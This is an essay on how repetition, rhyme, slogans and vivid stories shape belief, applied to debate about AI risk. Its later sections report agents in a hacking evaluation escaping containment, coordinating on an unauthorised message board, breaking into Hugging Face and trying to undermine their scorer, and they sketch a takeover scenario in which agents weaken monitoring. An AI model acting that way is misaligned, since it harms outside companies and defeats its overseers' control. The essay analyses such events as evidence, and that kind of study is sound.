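A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a source is *α* times as likely to make any particular true statement as any particular false one, and that it chooses each statement afresh. Every time a listener hears the statement, the odds that it is true are multiplied by *α*:

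odds after *n* hearings = starting odds × *α*ⁿ

If a statement starts at even odds and *α* = 1.5, hearing it once raises the probability that it is true to 60 per cent, and hearing it twice raises it to 69 per cent. If *α* is 1, the source is no better than chance and repetition should not change the listener's belief. If *α* is below 1, the listener should believe the statement less each time. Repetition can add support only if the source sometimes errs, because hearing a statement once from a source that never erred would be conclusive.

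Orchinik and colleagues tested the prediction about dishonest sources on nearly 5,000 people. One group saw 12 true headlines out of 16, and another saw 4 out of 16. Repetition had a much smaller effect in the second group, and most people there showed no effect, according to the abstract of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*. In a second study, with 2,484 people and statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, trust in the speaker predicted the effect better than how familiar or surprising the statement was.

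Other results fit the model less well. Ye and colleagues found that the share of true statements in an experiment made no difference to the effect. That may be because people can't tell true trivia from false, and so don't notice that a list is unreliable, whereas they can often recognise a fake headline. But in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) told participants where claims came from, labelling product claims as advertising, as scientific findings or not at all. Advertising made up 20 per cent of the list for one group and 60 per cent for the other, and repetition raised ratings equally in both. Earlier research with such lists found that people remember whether most of the claims were advertising, but they apparently don't use that knowledge when they judge truth. Perhaps they consider advertisements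 biased rather than false, but a sensible rule for judging truth should still give biased sources less weight.

Overall, the evidence suggests that people tend to believe claims they have heard repeatedly, which serves them well when sources are honest. They seem to adjust this habit when a claim is obviously false, but not when it is only likely to be false.

The habit of believing repeated claims serves people poorly in the debate about AI, even if it is sensible elsewhere. Suppose one camp repeats the claim that the danger is unreal, the other repeats the opposite, and a listener finds them equally credible. In the simplified model, the repetitions cancel out if they are equally frequent. But if the listener hears the dismissive claim ten times and the alarmist one five times, with *α* = 1.5, the odds shift towards the dismissive claim by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A listener who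 began undecided would end up 88 per cent sure that the danger is unreal, only because they heard that claim more often.

The arithmetic is wrong because repetitions are counted as new evidence. Someone who has misjudged AI will make the same mistake in every interview, probably with conviction, so hearing Amodei's forecast or Huang's assurance ten times provides no more evidence than hearing it once. Counting each repetition would be reasonable if errors were like slips of the tongue, which seldom recur. A careful listener would count independent judgments and ask what each is based on, but Pillai and Fazio's participants did not believe a claim more when it came from three speakers instead of one.

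Listeners also cannot easily learn which camp deserves less trust. The people who saw mostly false headlines could recognise many of them as false, but nobody can yet tell which forecasts about what AI agents will be able to do in five years are false. Listeners may instead rely on the people they already trust. If the Biden and Trump study is a guide, repetition would then mostly make each camp's claims more believable to its own followers.

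### Repetition outside the laboratory

The third premise, that the effect is large enough to matter, depends on what happens outside experiments that pay people to read statements. Hassan and Barber point to a natural comparison from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On Fox News, Tucker Carlson warned about the virus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity played it down until the middle of March. Among viewers aged 55 or over, a one-standard-deviation increase in viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with about a third more cases in mid-March and a third more deaths in early April. The comparison shows a dismissive claim doing harm, but it can't isolate the effect of repetition, because the audiences also heard different arguments from presenters they trusted.

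A randomized experiment gives a more sober picture. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and had registered voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's position.

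The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical ballot. The covert campaign shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

This is partly because the covert message seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The estimated effect on users who did receive the message was still only 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier habits gave the chatbot more openings received its arguments more than twice as often as those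 with the fewest, but did not change their minds any more than those users did. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some users still noticed the covert message, and the group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

None of this directly tests the illusory truth effect. In a laboratory, people read a sentence because the task requires it, and then rate that same sentence. The chatbot's users saw varied arguments while they were busy with something else, and Velez and colleagues measured their support for a policy. A user could have come to find a sentence about basic income more believable and still opposed the payment because of its cost. The 1-point finding therefore doesn't contradict the text-message study, in which repetition raised truth ratings in everyday life. However, participants in that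 study earned five cents for each message they answered, so they had a reason to read every one.

Velez and colleagues measured the 21 points straight after one sustained argument, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of repetition either. The effect of 0.36 describes attitudes to a policy after an argument, while the 0.37 in Ye and colleagues' review describes truth ratings of sentences that people had merely seen before, so their similarity is a coincidence.

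For claims about AI, how often people hear a claim matters as much as how strongly repetition affects belief. A speaker may repeat a line a hundred times while most voters hear it once or never, and those who do hear it may be half listening. Laboratory studies estimate how much a second hearing adds to a claim's perceived truth once people have taken in the first. To work out what repetition does to public belief, researchers would also need to know how many people take in a given claim about AI, and how often.

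## Rhyme, reversal and the short slogan

A well-turned phrase might make a claim seem truer the first time people hear it, before repetition can have any effect. Psychologists have tested this by rewording sayings to remove their style without changing their meaning.

### Rhyme

In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) took 30 little-known rhyming sayings from dictionaries of proverbs and aphorisms. They wrote two unrhymed versions of each by replacing either rhyming word with a synonym, so "Woes unite foes" became "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Twenty students first confirmed that they didn't know the originals and saw no difference in meaning. Sixty others then rated 10 sayings in rhyme and 20 in reworded form, on scales from 1 to 9.

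The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 for how accurately they described human behaviour, and the two reworded versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. SciTechDaily's *The Rhyme-as-Reason Effect* (2022) describes the rhyming versions as 22 per cent more accurate, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same nine points had run from 0 to 8, the advantage would have been 27 per cent.

The result also needs to hold across different sayings, since the finding about food additives did not hold up with new names. The evidence that it does is weaker than it looks. The overall test across the 30 sayings was significant, but the direct comparison of rhyming with reworded versions gave *F*(1, 58) = 3.91. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh report this as significant, although it falls below the usual 5 per cent threshold of 4.01. Some of the rewordings were also clumsy, such as "Great spenders are bad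 loaners", and students may have rated them lower for that reason.

In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), people again judged sayings less accurate when rewording removed the rhyme. *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama* (Tonković and Marković, 2025) reports that the study also included sayings that had never rhymed, such as "Fools live poor to die rich". Rewording these, for example by changing "rich" to "wealthy", didn't affect how accurate they seemed, so rewording alone doesn't explain the result.

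It is less clear that rhyme works by making a statement easier to process. The students in the 1999 experiment found the rhyming and reworded versions equally easy to understand. In *Rhyme as reason*, Blohm, Dera and Willems (2023) tracked the eye movements of 54 people reading Dutch couplets. Rhyme made the couplets seem more meaningful but did not generally speed up reading, although differences in the time spent on the rhyming words accounted for part of this effect. People may like the sound and take beauty for truth, which is why McGlone and Tofighbakhsh named the effect after Keats.

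### Telling people to ignore the style

When McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked their 60 students whether rhyming sayings describe people more accurately, all said no. The students evidently had not noticed how rhyme affected their own ratings, or had not thought of it as a reason for them.

In the follow-up, the advantage of rhyme shrank among participants who were cautioned to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. Tonković and Marković repeated the experiment in Croatian with 153 young adults, who rated sayings from 1 to 7. Under ordinary instructions, rhyming sayings averaged 5.28 and their reworded versions 5.04. A second group read an extra sentence in bold type asking them to consider only the meaning, and their average ratings were 5.19 and 5.10.

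The gap fell from 0.24 to 0.09, but a change that small could easily be due to chance. Tonković and Marković conclude that the effect survives the instruction, but their figures are also compatible with the instruction having removed more than half of it. They point out that an experimenter read the original caution aloud, and that it was fuller, explaining that a sentence can seem poetic without being accurate. SciTechDaily calls the bias "quite easy to neutralize", but two experiments with different results can't support a claim that strong.

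If such a caution works, it has an advantage over the general warning about exaggeration described earlier. That warning lowered belief in true and false claims alike, whereas in the Croatian study, sayings that had never rhymed were rated almost the same with the instruction (4.93) as without it (4.96).

### Reversed phrases

"All for one, one for all" repeats its key words in reverse order, a pattern called antimetabole (A-B-B-A). Speechwriters are fond of it. *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty*, by Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues, reports four experiments on the pattern with 797 people in all.

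In *Expressions such as “all for one, one for all” are perceived as more accurate*, Kara-Yakoubian (2022) made the comparison sentences by rewording the originals. For example, "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice" became "It's nice to be important, but it's more critical to be kind". As with the rhymes, a pilot group had judged the two versions to mean the same thing.

| Experiment | People | Reversed phrase | Reworded | Difference | Difference ÷ standard deviation |
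|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 6.28 | 6.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 206 | 5.04 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 205 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 186 | 4.85 | 4.71 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The differences were tiny, though statistically significant in every experiment except the second. The first experiment used the same 9-point scale as the original rhyme study, and its gap was about a sixth as large. The largest effect, 0.09, would turn an even split among readers into roughly 54 to 46. Researchers can detect effects this small because each person rates many sentences.

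The third experiment replaced one half of each phrase to break the pattern more thoroughly, but the gap was still only 0.07.

In the fourth experiment, people also responded to the reversed phrases about 11 per cent faster, and this speed partly explained the higher ratings. That fits the fluency account better than the evidence on rhyme does. But a reversed phrase uses the same words twice, and repeated words are easier to read in any order. To show that the reversal matters, an experiment would have to compare reversed phrases with phrases that repeat their words without reversing them.

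### Concrete wording

Advice on persuasive writing often recommends concrete language, and a 2010 experiment by Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke seemed to support it. Their 46 participants were more inclined to believe trivia with an active, concrete verb ("The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson") than the same trivia in a more abstract form ("The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens"). Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play. The effect was moderate, at *d*z = 0.48. Because *d*z divides the average difference by how much that difference varies from person to person, it is not interchangeable with *d*.

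*The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the experiment with about ten times as many people. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, and Hansen checked their translations. On a scale from 1 to 6, the 246 people tested in person rated concrete statements 3.57 and abstract ones 3.54 on average. The 220 tested online rated them 3.66 and 3.63. The effect sizes were 0.08 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error ruled out an effect near the original size.

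Independent raters had found the concrete versions much more concrete, so the materials don't explain the null result. A very small effect may still exist. But Henderson and colleagues changed little more than the verb, so their result has no bearing on whether a vivid story about an AI agent persuades people better than a dry summary.

Of these three stylistic features, rhyme has the largest reported effect, but its size is uncertain. Rhyme raised ratings by about a seventh of the scale's range in the original American study but only a twenty-fifth in the Croatian one. Reversal raised them by at most a fortieth. A single repetition raised them by about an eighth in Hassan and Barber's experiment, and many more studies support that effect. Unless the original rhyme result is typical, a good slogan may gain more influence from being repeated than from its style.

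### Slogans about AI

None of the best-known slogans about AI danger rhymes, and few use a true reversal. The Harvard Business School professor Karim Lakhani came close to one in 2023 when he said of jobs that AI won't replace humans, but humans with AI will replace humans without it. The experiments on style therefore apply to the debate about danger only by analogy.

The analogy may be poor for people with settled views. SciTechDaily describes a study by Filkuková and Klempe in which rhyme helped product advertisements more than campaigns on social issues, possibly because people already have strong opinions on those issues. Slogans that are easy to process may also be harder to remember. Bayes Business School's *New study reveals best words for brand slogans* reports that people preferred short slogans made of common, abstract words, but that these features also made slogans less memorable.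 These findings suggest that "stochastic parrot", with its unfamiliar adjective, should be less likeable but more memorable than a plainer phrase.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a March 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They applied it to language models that string words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". They meant it as a warning, partly because readers tend to see understanding behind fluent text. Others have since used it to suggest that a mere mimic can't be much of a threat.

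In plain words, the dismissive version is "Language models pick words by probability, only recombine what they have read and understand none of it, so they aren't dangerous." It makes four claims:

- Models pick words by probability. This is as true in late 2026 as it was in 2021.
- They only recombine what they have read. This has aged badly. Language models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and companies now also train them on whether their answers work.
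- They understand nothing. People still disagree about this, largely because they disagree about what understanding is.
- They are therefore harmless. This doesn't follow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in, whatever they did or didn't understand.

The plain version is duller, but the word "so" makes its inference explicit. The slogan omits that step, and listeners who fill it in themselves may not notice that it needs an argument.

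The comparison with Mars goes back to March 2015, when Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. A plain version, such as "Dangerous AI is so remote that working on it now would be a waste of effort," loses the ridicule but also some of the reasoning. Ng thought that nobody could plan sensibly for evil AI yet, just as nobody can plan sensibly for crowding in a Martian city before knowing how people would live there.

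His comparison implies that the danger is far off, that nothing like it exists yet, that early work would be guesswork and that there will be time to act later. Two of these claims are now out of date. AI agents have escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, which is at least a small example of losing control. Work on control is no longer guesswork either, and even Huang wants better containment for agents. People still disagree about how far off the larger dangers are and whether there will be time to act.

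In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe. His comparison is as easy to grasp as Ng's but supports the opposite conclusion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In the book, they explain that "it" is an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, and predict that everyone will die if anyone builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques". The slogan loses content here, because a reader who sees only the cover won't learn what "it" is or that the prediction depends on how it is built.

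Even the longer version combines several claims:

1. A superintelligence built with present methods would have aims that its builders did not intend.
2. This would happen however careful the builders were.
3. The system would be able to overpower humanity.
4. It would use that power in a way that left nobody alive.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. The Hugging Face break-in supports the first claim a little, since nobody wanted the agents to attack an outside company. It offers less support for the second, because the test ran with the safety classifiers off. Security professionals disagree about whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet, which would be a much smaller feat than the third claim requires. The fourth has the least evidence, because it concerns what a system would do once nothing could stop it.

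If a reader thinks the first claim is 80 per cent likely, and each later claim is 80 per cent likely given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Such a reader would be terrified, but should still rate the title as probably false. Soares has objected to this kind of reasoning, arguing that many different routes lead to disaster, so avoiding one doesn't make people safe. That objection is fair when the claims are steps in one particular story, but the book's conclusion needs all four claims to be true.

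Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is hard to compare with the title because it covers the next decade whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. If he put the chance of someone building one in that time at one in two, and all the danger came from it, his estimate would imply a risk of more than 20 per cent once it was built. That is alarming, but "everyone dies" rules out any other outcome.

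An earlier line of Yudkowsky's loses less meaning when restated. In an essay published in 2008, he wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Put plainly, an AI with no ill will towards people could still kill them if it had a use for the resources they need. The plain version is less chilling and adds a "could", but it keeps nearly all of the meaning.

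The central claim, that harm doesn't require malice, looks sound in late 2026. What the agents did in the hacking test can be explained without supposing that they disliked Hugging Face. The line also depends on the assumptions that an AI would have goals large enough to need the matter people are made of, and that it could take that matter. There is no more direct evidence for these assumptions than for the book's.

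### Does good prose tend to be right?

Paul Graham (2025), an essayist and investor in technology companies, argues in *Good Writing* that writing that sounds good is more likely to be right. If he is right, people have a reason to trust a well-made sentence.

He argues from his own experience that sound and sense are related. If they weren't, a writer who kept improving one would eventually have to sacrifice the other, but he says he never has to choose between the sentence that sounds best and the one that expresses the idea best. He offers two explanations. The first is that a writer reworking an awkward passage won't accept a change that makes it less true, so any change in the ideas is an improvement. The second is that easy prose makes mistakes easier for the author to notice while rereading a passage, perhaps 50 or 100 times.

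Graham could be right that essays that sound good are more likely to be right, even if readers overrate rhymes. The experiments on rhyme and reversal hold meaning constant and measure how style changes people's ratings, so they can't show whether stylish statements are more often true in ordinary life.

But Graham limits the claim to writing used to develop ideas, and most slogans come afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares had been making their case for years before they chose a title. Shortening the sentence in their book to six words improved its sound but removed its qualifications, a trade-off Graham says he never faces. Graham's argument fits the line about atoms better, since Yudkowsky wrote it as part of an essay and it makes a real point about malice.

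Graham also makes an exception for liars, who he says can write beautifully by almost believing a false premise and reasoning well from it. He concludes that good prose indicates internal consistency, and that if "the writer is honest, internal consistency and truth converge". This is the weakest step in his argument, because an honest writer can also start from a false premise. Ng and Yudkowsky both appear to have meant what they said, and each view is internally consistent, but they can't both be right about whether the work was worth starting in 2015.

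The writer Graham describes rereads a sentence and fixes whatever seems wrong, but people who repeat a slogan rarely revise it for accuracy, and they may well choose it because it is short or funny. Most of Ng's and Yudkowsky's statements about AI are longer and more careful than the ones people quote.

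## Vivid incidents and detailed scenarios

Stories include details that slogans leave out. Someone who hears that hundreds of AI agents broke into a company, and that some called themselves a "swarm", has more to picture than someone who hears only that agents can be hard to contain.

Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a message is, which is separate from whether the message provides evidence. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. A scene from *The Terminator* is vivid but is no evidence about real machines, and a table of accident rates may be strong evidence even though it is hard to picture. A real incident can be both vivid and good evidence, so changing one's mind after hearing about one is not necessarily a mistake.

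### Do vivid messages persuade more?

Advertisers and health campaigners mostly assume that vivid messages are more persuasive. When the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982, they concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote that verdict and describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive, though it changed their attitudes no more than a less vivid one did. This may explain why the assumption survives. In another study, listeners agreed less with an editorial when its wording was concrete, perhaps because the vivid details distracted them from the argument.

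Blondé and Girandola then pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. Vivid messages changed attitudes by *d* = 0.31 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43) and intentions by 0.39. Without the outlying studies, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. Blondé and Girandola treat their conclusion as unchanged, but an effect of 0.31 would turn an even split into about 62 to 38, while one of 0.17 would turn it into only about 57 to 43. Even the lower figure may be too high, because they had to leave out 30 of the 57 eligible articles and dropped non-significant results reported without averages and standard deviations.

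Vividness may help warnings the least, since its effect on attitudes was about 0.4 larger for pleasant topics, such as products for sale, than for unpleasant ones, such as disease. The effect was also larger in studies where people remembered more of the message, though only eight studies measured memory. None of these figures measures how true people thought the message was.

Other reviews compare stories with statistics. In health research, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more effect on what people intended to do. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised people's sense of risk, particularly on video. If the same is true for AI, a story about an AI agent might make someone more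 worried and readier to act, but not much surer that any particular claim is true.

Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, found that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, and that statistics are more persuasive when the threat is mild, the issue is unrelated to health or the harm would fall on others. An AI catastrophe would be severe, which favors anecdotes. But it isn't a health issue in the usual sense, and many people picture it happening to somebody else, which favors statistics.

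Choosing between a story and a set of figures probably makes little difference to how persuasive a message is. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) examined 1,149 studies of 30 such choices. The typical average difference was a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. They also calculated prediction intervals, which give the range of results to expect from the next study. These included both positive and negative values, so the version that persuades better on average will sometimes persuade worse. A small difference between two versions doesn't mean that neither persuades, since both may work well.

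### What comes easily to mind

Vividness could also affect belief later, by making an event easier to remember. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, people heard lists of 39 names, such as one with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 people who then judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

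Norbert Schwarz and colleagues later separated ease of remembering from the amount remembered. People who had to describe twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to describe six. The first group had produced more examples, but the last few were hard to find. Ease of recall is therefore a kind of fluency, and people seem to interpret it much as they interpret ease of reading.

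The shortcut works well when memories are a fair sample of events, but memories of AI agents come mostly from the news. Many people remember the break-in at Hugging Face but not the uneventful runs, because reporters don't write about those. *When and why do people act on flawed science* describes a similar mistake by students choosing courses, who followed a few other students' recommendations rather than the average ratings of hundreds.

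Judging by recall can also make a danger seem too small. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so a person who relies on memory will put its probability near zero, whatever the facts about AI. Fiction can make such a danger easier to imagine, but it may also make it seem unreal. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* quotes a line from an Associated Press report on the Hugging Face incident, "to be fair, James Cameron did warn us", which refers to the director of *The Terminator*.

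### Steps and alternatives

Each detail a forecaster adds to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose an agent escapes a test, hides copies of itself on outside computers, earns money to run them, builds a more capable successor and takes over a country's power grid. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chances multiply, as with the claims behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the whole story has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵).

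A detailed story about how an AI system takes over a power grid cannot be more likely than the bare claim that one will, because the claim comes true if the story does and also if an AI takes over the grid some other way. Someone who judges the story more likely has committed the conjunction fallacy.

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman found that professional forecasters made the error of rating a detailed scenario as more likely than one part of it. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

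Critics reply that people often misread such questions, and that someone who sees both versions together may take the shorter one to mean a suspension *without* an invasion, which would make their answers consistent. That can't explain this result, because each forecaster saw only one version. But people make the error much less often when they count cases out of a hundred instead of estimating a probability, so it may depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

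Detail can also make reassuring stories more convincing. "Engineers will isolate agents as they once isolated web pages, insurers will refuse to cover companies that don't, and the break-ins will stop" sounds better founded than "the break-ins will stop", although more things have to happen for it to be true.

Detail also affects judgment when it lists alternatives instead of steps. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen person who had died in the previous year had died of natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and their averages added up to 73 per cent. Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994) explains the gap by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description *A* has some support *s*(*A*),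 the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

*s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

The words "heart disease" and "cancer" bring to mind evidence that "natural causes" does not, so support for the event rises even though the event is the same.

A pollster who asks for the likelihood of "a catastrophe caused by AI" should get a lower estimate than one who names engineered viruses, attacks on power grids and a loss of control over AI agents. The higher estimate may be more accurate, since people may overlook real dangers when the question doesn't name them. A speaker can also raise confidence in safety by listing ways people might prevent a disaster.

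Later experiments by Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unlikely examples lowers the estimate instead. Something like this may have happened in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A reader replied with seven ways in which a takeover might happen, including superhuman nanotechnology and a sudden robot coup, and concluded that most of them would not be available in the next six months. The reader might have reached a different conclusion from a list of more ordinary scenarios.

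Splitting a single route to an outcome into many steps can make the estimated probability too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump about an even chance at each and arrived at 2 per cent. The flaw is that a candidate who clears four hurdles is evidently stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fifth should be better than even. Trump won the nomination, though that alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because things with a 2 per cent chance do happen.

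The resulting error can be large. Suppose that a takeover needs five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance when considered alone. Multiplying them gives about 3 per cent. But suppose that every step depends on whether AI systems can deceive the people overseeing them, which is itself a toss-up. If they can, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and if they can't, each has 10 per cent. Every step taken alone still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance of all five is

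½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30.

People hesitate to call any step 98 per cent likely, which adds to the problem. Six steps at 98 per cent each multiply to 89 per cent, while six at 85 per cent multiply to 38 per cent.

In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to avoid the first mistake by making each probability conditional on the steps before it. His six probabilities ranged from 40 to 95 per cent and multiplied to about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Soares still considered the method an example of the fallacy. Carlsmith has since raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

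Both errors can affect how readers judge Cotra's account of what might follow the Hugging Face incident. In it, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw newer models into it, weaken the monitoring, and gain control as the company, and eventually governments, hand them more work. Readers gripped by the story may forget that any of these steps could fail. If they instead estimate the risk by multiplying cautious probabilities for each step, they may forget that disabling the monitoring would make the later steps easier and that a takeover could happen in other ways.

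### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been given a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got around the controls, exchanged messages and reached the internet. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that 700 joined the attack. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the known damage was limited. The agents accessed several credentials and a small set of internal data, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models.

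Journalists told this story in different ways. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* said that the agent "ran amok". Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described "something terrifying" and a "multistep plot of its own creation". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* covered the same announcement mostly in the language of an ordinary security breach. By the end of the summer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was describing three successive "AI civilisations" whose members sacrificed themselves for one another. VUB, a university in Brussels, called this framing anthropomorphic.

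Whether "went rogue" is accurate depends on what the phrase means. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that it fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected the phrase in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. He compared the models to a dog that runs through an open garden gate to fetch a ball from the park. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts almost all of Buckley's facts but finds the framing misleading, because readers will take "didn't go rogue" to mean that they needn't worry. An AI that follows its orders can still be dangerous, as in the thought experiment where an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world.

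Buckley's comparison to dogs looks weaker after OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month later. It quotes reasoning that the agents, unlike dogs, wrote down as they worked. Some noted that attacking an outside company was probably out of bounds and then carried on, while others declined to take part because it was unethical.

The second version of the story is about cheating. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in to obtain the test solutions, and the same day *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that they had done so "in order to cheat on an evaluation". Anyone who has sat an exam can understand that. The models did cheat, but mostly they were not after the solutions. Cotra also believed they were when she joined the investigation, and then learned that the agents had found a way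 to work out the answers within hours. The agents wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers, so most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

The accurate version is harder to follow than the story of a stolen answer key, and arguably more worrying. A thief who wanted the answers would stop once he had them, but these agents already had them and continued for days, trying to undermine the system that graded them.

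In the third version, people failed to contain a dangerous test. Newport, a computer scientist, blames OpenAI's "sloppiness" and tells most readers that they have little to worry about. The charge of sloppiness is well supported, since OpenAI found that its existing monitoring, which it had not applied to these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This version also keeps the company's responsibility in view, whereas verbs such as "escape" obscure it, as Ahmed (2026) complains in *Going rogue*. But sloppiness doesn't justify Newport's reassurance. If safety depends on containment, a leading company's failure to contain its own models is a reason for concern. The agents also exploited flaws that nobody had known about.

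Some people dismissed the incident as marketing. Live Science points out that OpenAI's account did advertise its models' abilities while warning about them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* answers that the incident would be odd marketing, since OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with law enforcement involved. Hugging Face also had an interest in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* accuses the company's chief executive of encouraging the claim that a freely available Chinese model heroically fought off the attack, when the model actually analysed the records afterwards.

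### What the incident is evidence for

By August 2026, the incident had settled one claim that a careful person could still have doubted in June, namely that AI agents can get out of a test environment and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to.

The incident offers much less support for the claim that agents are malicious. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that their attempts to disguise what they had done were mostly aimed at the scorer. The incident also doesn't show that an everyday assistant is likely to behave this way. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This result is a better guide to the rate than the memory of one break-in, though it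 is the company's own measurement and even the lower rate may still matter when millions of people use the product.

How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover depends on what they expected beforehand. A listener might put that chance at 10 per cent, and think an incident like this had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if AI is heading for a takeover and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. The incident then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the estimate from 10 to about 14 per cent. The estimate should rise much more for a listener who had thought such incidents almost impossible without a serious underlying danger, and hardly at all for one who had expected an incident either way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the break-in as "textbook-perfect" misalignment but not "conceptually new or surprising",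 and ends with a template readers can use to write to their representatives in Congress.

Forty articles about one break-in count as one incident in this calculation, but separate incidents do add some evidence. Haggstrom notes that Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own soon afterwards, and Ahmed describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code.

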